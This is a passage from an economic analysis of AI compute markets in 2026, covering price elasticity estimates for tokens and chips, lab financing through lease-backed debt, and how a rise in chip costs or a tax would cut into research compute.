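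In July 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he expected the company to be short of capacity through 2027 and called its existing demand for 2028 "striking" (quoted in Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*). If he is right, the first two rows describe the market until about the end of 2027. But Jassy was explaining heavy spending to investors, and four months later some servers were going unsold.

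### Why the price rises of 2026 don't measure elasticity

Computing prices rose steeply in 2026, and buyers kept buying more. Between January and October, rents rose 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 chip and 120 per cent for its B200, according to Ornn data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported by Asianet Newsable. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from about $3 billion in the first, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. These increases don't necessarily mean that labs don't care about the price.

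That conclusion would be wrong because demand was growing at the same time. If Anthropic paid 40 per cent more for each unit of compute in the third quarter than in the first, it bought about 2.4 times as much. Those figures fit a company that ignores the price and whose needs grew 2.4-fold, but they fit equally well a company with a price elasticity of 1 whose needs grew 3.3-fold, or one with an elasticity of 2 whose needs grew 4.7-fold. We can't tell which case is right from prices and purchases alone.

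A sudden change in supply unrelated to demand would give a better measurement. The American rule of November 2026 came close, because data centres in South-East Asia had to look for American customers in place of Chinese ones. The B300's rent fell by about 7 per cent in a few weeks. If the rule made 3.5 per cent more compute available to American customers, their elasticity of demand would be about 0.5. If it made 14 per cent more available, the elasticity would be about 2. Nobody has published the actual increase. Investors were also growing nervous about AI in those weeks, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

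### Estimates of how users respond to price

Economists have better data on tokens than on chips. Most of the token data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices, so differences in use are more likely to reflect price than quality. In 32,539 daily observations, a company that charged 1 per cent more sold 1.11 per cent fewer tokens. A comparison that ignored differences between models gave a figure of only 0.55 per cent, because better models cost more and also attract more users.

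In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper tokens would have a similar effect in AI if they attracted so much extra use that total spending on them rose, which requires a market-wide elasticity above 1. The measured elasticity is near 1, but Demirer and colleagues think the market-wide figure is well below 1 in the short run. Many of the customers that a cheap provider gains come from other providers and wouldn't switch if every provider's price changed equally. OpenRouter's software also accounts for some of the measured response, because it automatically sends requests to cheaper providers.

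Other estimates are in the same range. Lisk (2026) found an average elasticity of 0.78 for products on OpenRouter. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, from the personal newsletter whoisnnamdi, estimated almost exactly 1 and found that price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in a given model's use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, calls demand inelastic overall, but notes that hobbyists gravitate to cheap models while businesses with critical tasks pay high prices. These studies use data from the same marketplace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

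The nearest thing to an experiment is a discount that OpenAI offered through OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. It applied to two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, while a third, Sol, stayed at full price. Three days in, OpenAI also cut its own list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and roughly 80 per cent for Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the results.

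| Model | Price cut from 30 July | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | – |

The elasticities in the last column overstate the effect of price. All three models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use might have grown anyway, though Sol's barely did. The deep price cuts on Terra and Luna also mostly moved customers from other models, and about three-quarters of the market share the two gained came from other companies. Their combined share of all OpenRouter tokens rose about 11-fold, from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, while the number of tokens they processed rose less than 14-fold, so total traffic can't have grown by more than about a third.

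OpenRouter also notes that nearly a third of the customers who tried the discounted models kept using them after the programme ended. This doesn't show that they stayed at full price, because OpenAI's lower list prices were still in effect.

A rise in chip costs would affect the whole market at once, so demand should respond less than these estimates suggest. Token prices would also rise by a smaller percentage than chip prices, because chips are only part of the price of a token. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI sells access to its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50 per cent. If chips make up the other half of the price and OpenAI passes on only its extra cost, a 25 per cent rise in chip prices raises token prices by 12.5 per cent. If the elasticity of demand for tokens is 1, customers then use 11 per cent fewer tokens, so the elasticity of demand for chips that serve users is about 0.5.

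This matters for research because the same lab pays for both serving and research. Suppose a lab earns $100 from customers and spends $50 on chips to serve them and $50 on research chips. After chip prices rise, its revenue is still $100, because its higher prices exactly offset lower use, but serving now costs about $56. The remaining $44 buys 29 per cent less research compute. The lab's total compute falls by 20 per cent, as it would with any fixed budget, but most of the loss is in research. If the lab raises its own prices by the full 25 per cent to keep its margin, research compute falls by only 20 per cent.

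A lab that relies on investors' money isn't bound by this arithmetic until the money runs out. None of these studies estimates how much labs' demand for research compute responds to price, which is the number that matters most for progress.

### Whether labs can borrow the difference

If labs can always raise more money, they can respond to a 25 per cent cost increase by borrowing 25 per cent more, and lose no compute. In August 2026 Epoch AI examined how Anthropic paid for the expansion it had announced the previous November, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the borrowing, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs).

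1. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
2. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders hand over the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying.
3. Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, promises to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

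The lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the main part of the debt, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid last, so Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference in rates. Another $15.2 billion has been raised under similar arrangements for five data centres for Anthropic, with Google backing the rent.

The lenders' doubts cost Anthropic little because the interest rates are fairly low. If Anthropic repaid $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years at about 6 per cent, it would pay roughly $8.2 billion a year. An interest rate of 8.5 per cent on the whole sum would raise that to about $8.8 billion, the same effect as a 7 per cent rise in the chip price. A 25 per cent rise in the chip price would raise the annual payment from $8.2 billion to $10.2 billion. Anthropic could have afforded any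 of these payments, since its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May.

For deals of this size, these terms support Epoch's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, especially since lenders provided much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged. The evidence is weaker for the next step, in which Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would cost up to $690 billion, about 20 times what they have arranged so far. Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited sums, and if one large AI company defaulted, lenders would charge all the others higher interest.

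The Information has reported the opposite view, that capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck. It based this on a consultancy's projection that data centres might need 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost approaching $7 trillion, and discussed it with executives from three cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies borrow heavily to build and don't have a chip designer's profits to draw on, so a shortage of capital would affect them before the frontier labs. Their shares were among those that fell most when AI stocks dropped in October 2026. In the same month, SpaceX obtained $40 billion of debt to buy chips, according to Elon Musk, so lenders were still willing to lend to large borrowers.

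If compute were more expensive, a lab would reach its financing limit sooner. Once lenders set a maximum, the lab's budget is fixed, so any increase in the price of chips reduces the compute it can buy.

### Whether scarcity produces better methods

Some people expect high prices to do less harm than these calculations suggest, because a lab that pays more for compute has more reason to use it well. Epoch thinks a shortage may lead AI companies to work harder on serving their models efficiently. DeepSeek's engineering and Sundar Pichai's remarks about useful limits fit this idea.

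OpenAI says that work on the low-level software that runs GPT-5.6 helped cut the cost of serving it by 20 per cent. A saving of that size would cancel a 25 per cent rise in the price of chips (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). But OpenAI doesn't say that scarcity prompted the work, and a company with so many users would want the saving whatever chips cost. Only the extra savings caused by the higher price would reduce the effect of a tax, and nobody has measured them.

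Counting these savings separately may also count them twice. The exponent of 0.43 is based on researchers' estimates of how they would work with less compute, and some of them presumably allowed for smaller experiments and leaner code. Engineers who spend a year making a model cheaper to run also can't spend that time making it more capable, although the chips they save may make up for some of that loss.

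### Would labs pay almost any price?

Anthropic leased Colossus 1 at roughly twice the market rent, which is the best evidence that price hardly matters to a leading lab. If this reading is right, the first response in the identity is close to zero, and a moderate tax on compute would raise revenue without slowing frontier research.

Events at the end of the year don't fit this reading so well. Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, and SpaceX looked for new tenants at around $5 an hour, below the $6.53 that others were paying, according to Sen's summary of a SemiAnalysis report. There is no public explanation, and Anthropic may have had newer chips on the way. Musk had also said a week earlier that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. Still, a lab that would pay almost any price wouldn't usually give up 50,000 working chips.

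Labs also have a commercial reason to limit what they pay for compute. As Axios noted, they often buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and expensive capacity they don't need cuts into their margins. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter, so a 25 per cent price rise would have cost it about $10 billion a year, which it could have paid with the $131 billion it had in hand. If its spending grows fourfold again, the same price rise will cost $40 billion a year, and a company that ignored the price in 2026 may no longer be able to.

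The other reading is that higher costs start to matter once supply catches up. While factories are full, a tax comes mostly out of sellers' profits, but after several years it reduces the number of chips they make. This reading is more convincing for a lasting, broad tax because it needs only the ordinary assumption that suppliers invest less when they earn less. The first reading could still be right about 2026. The second is less convincing for a temporary price rise, which a lab can cover from its reserves and suppliers can wait out.

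The falling rents of November 2026 don't show that supply has caught up in the sense that matters here. Owners of unrented servers will accept lower rents to fill them, and would bear most of a new tax themselves. Labs' costs would rise instead if TSMC or the memory makers decided to expand more slowly, and chips from factories they start building in 2026 won't reach the labs until about 2029 or later.
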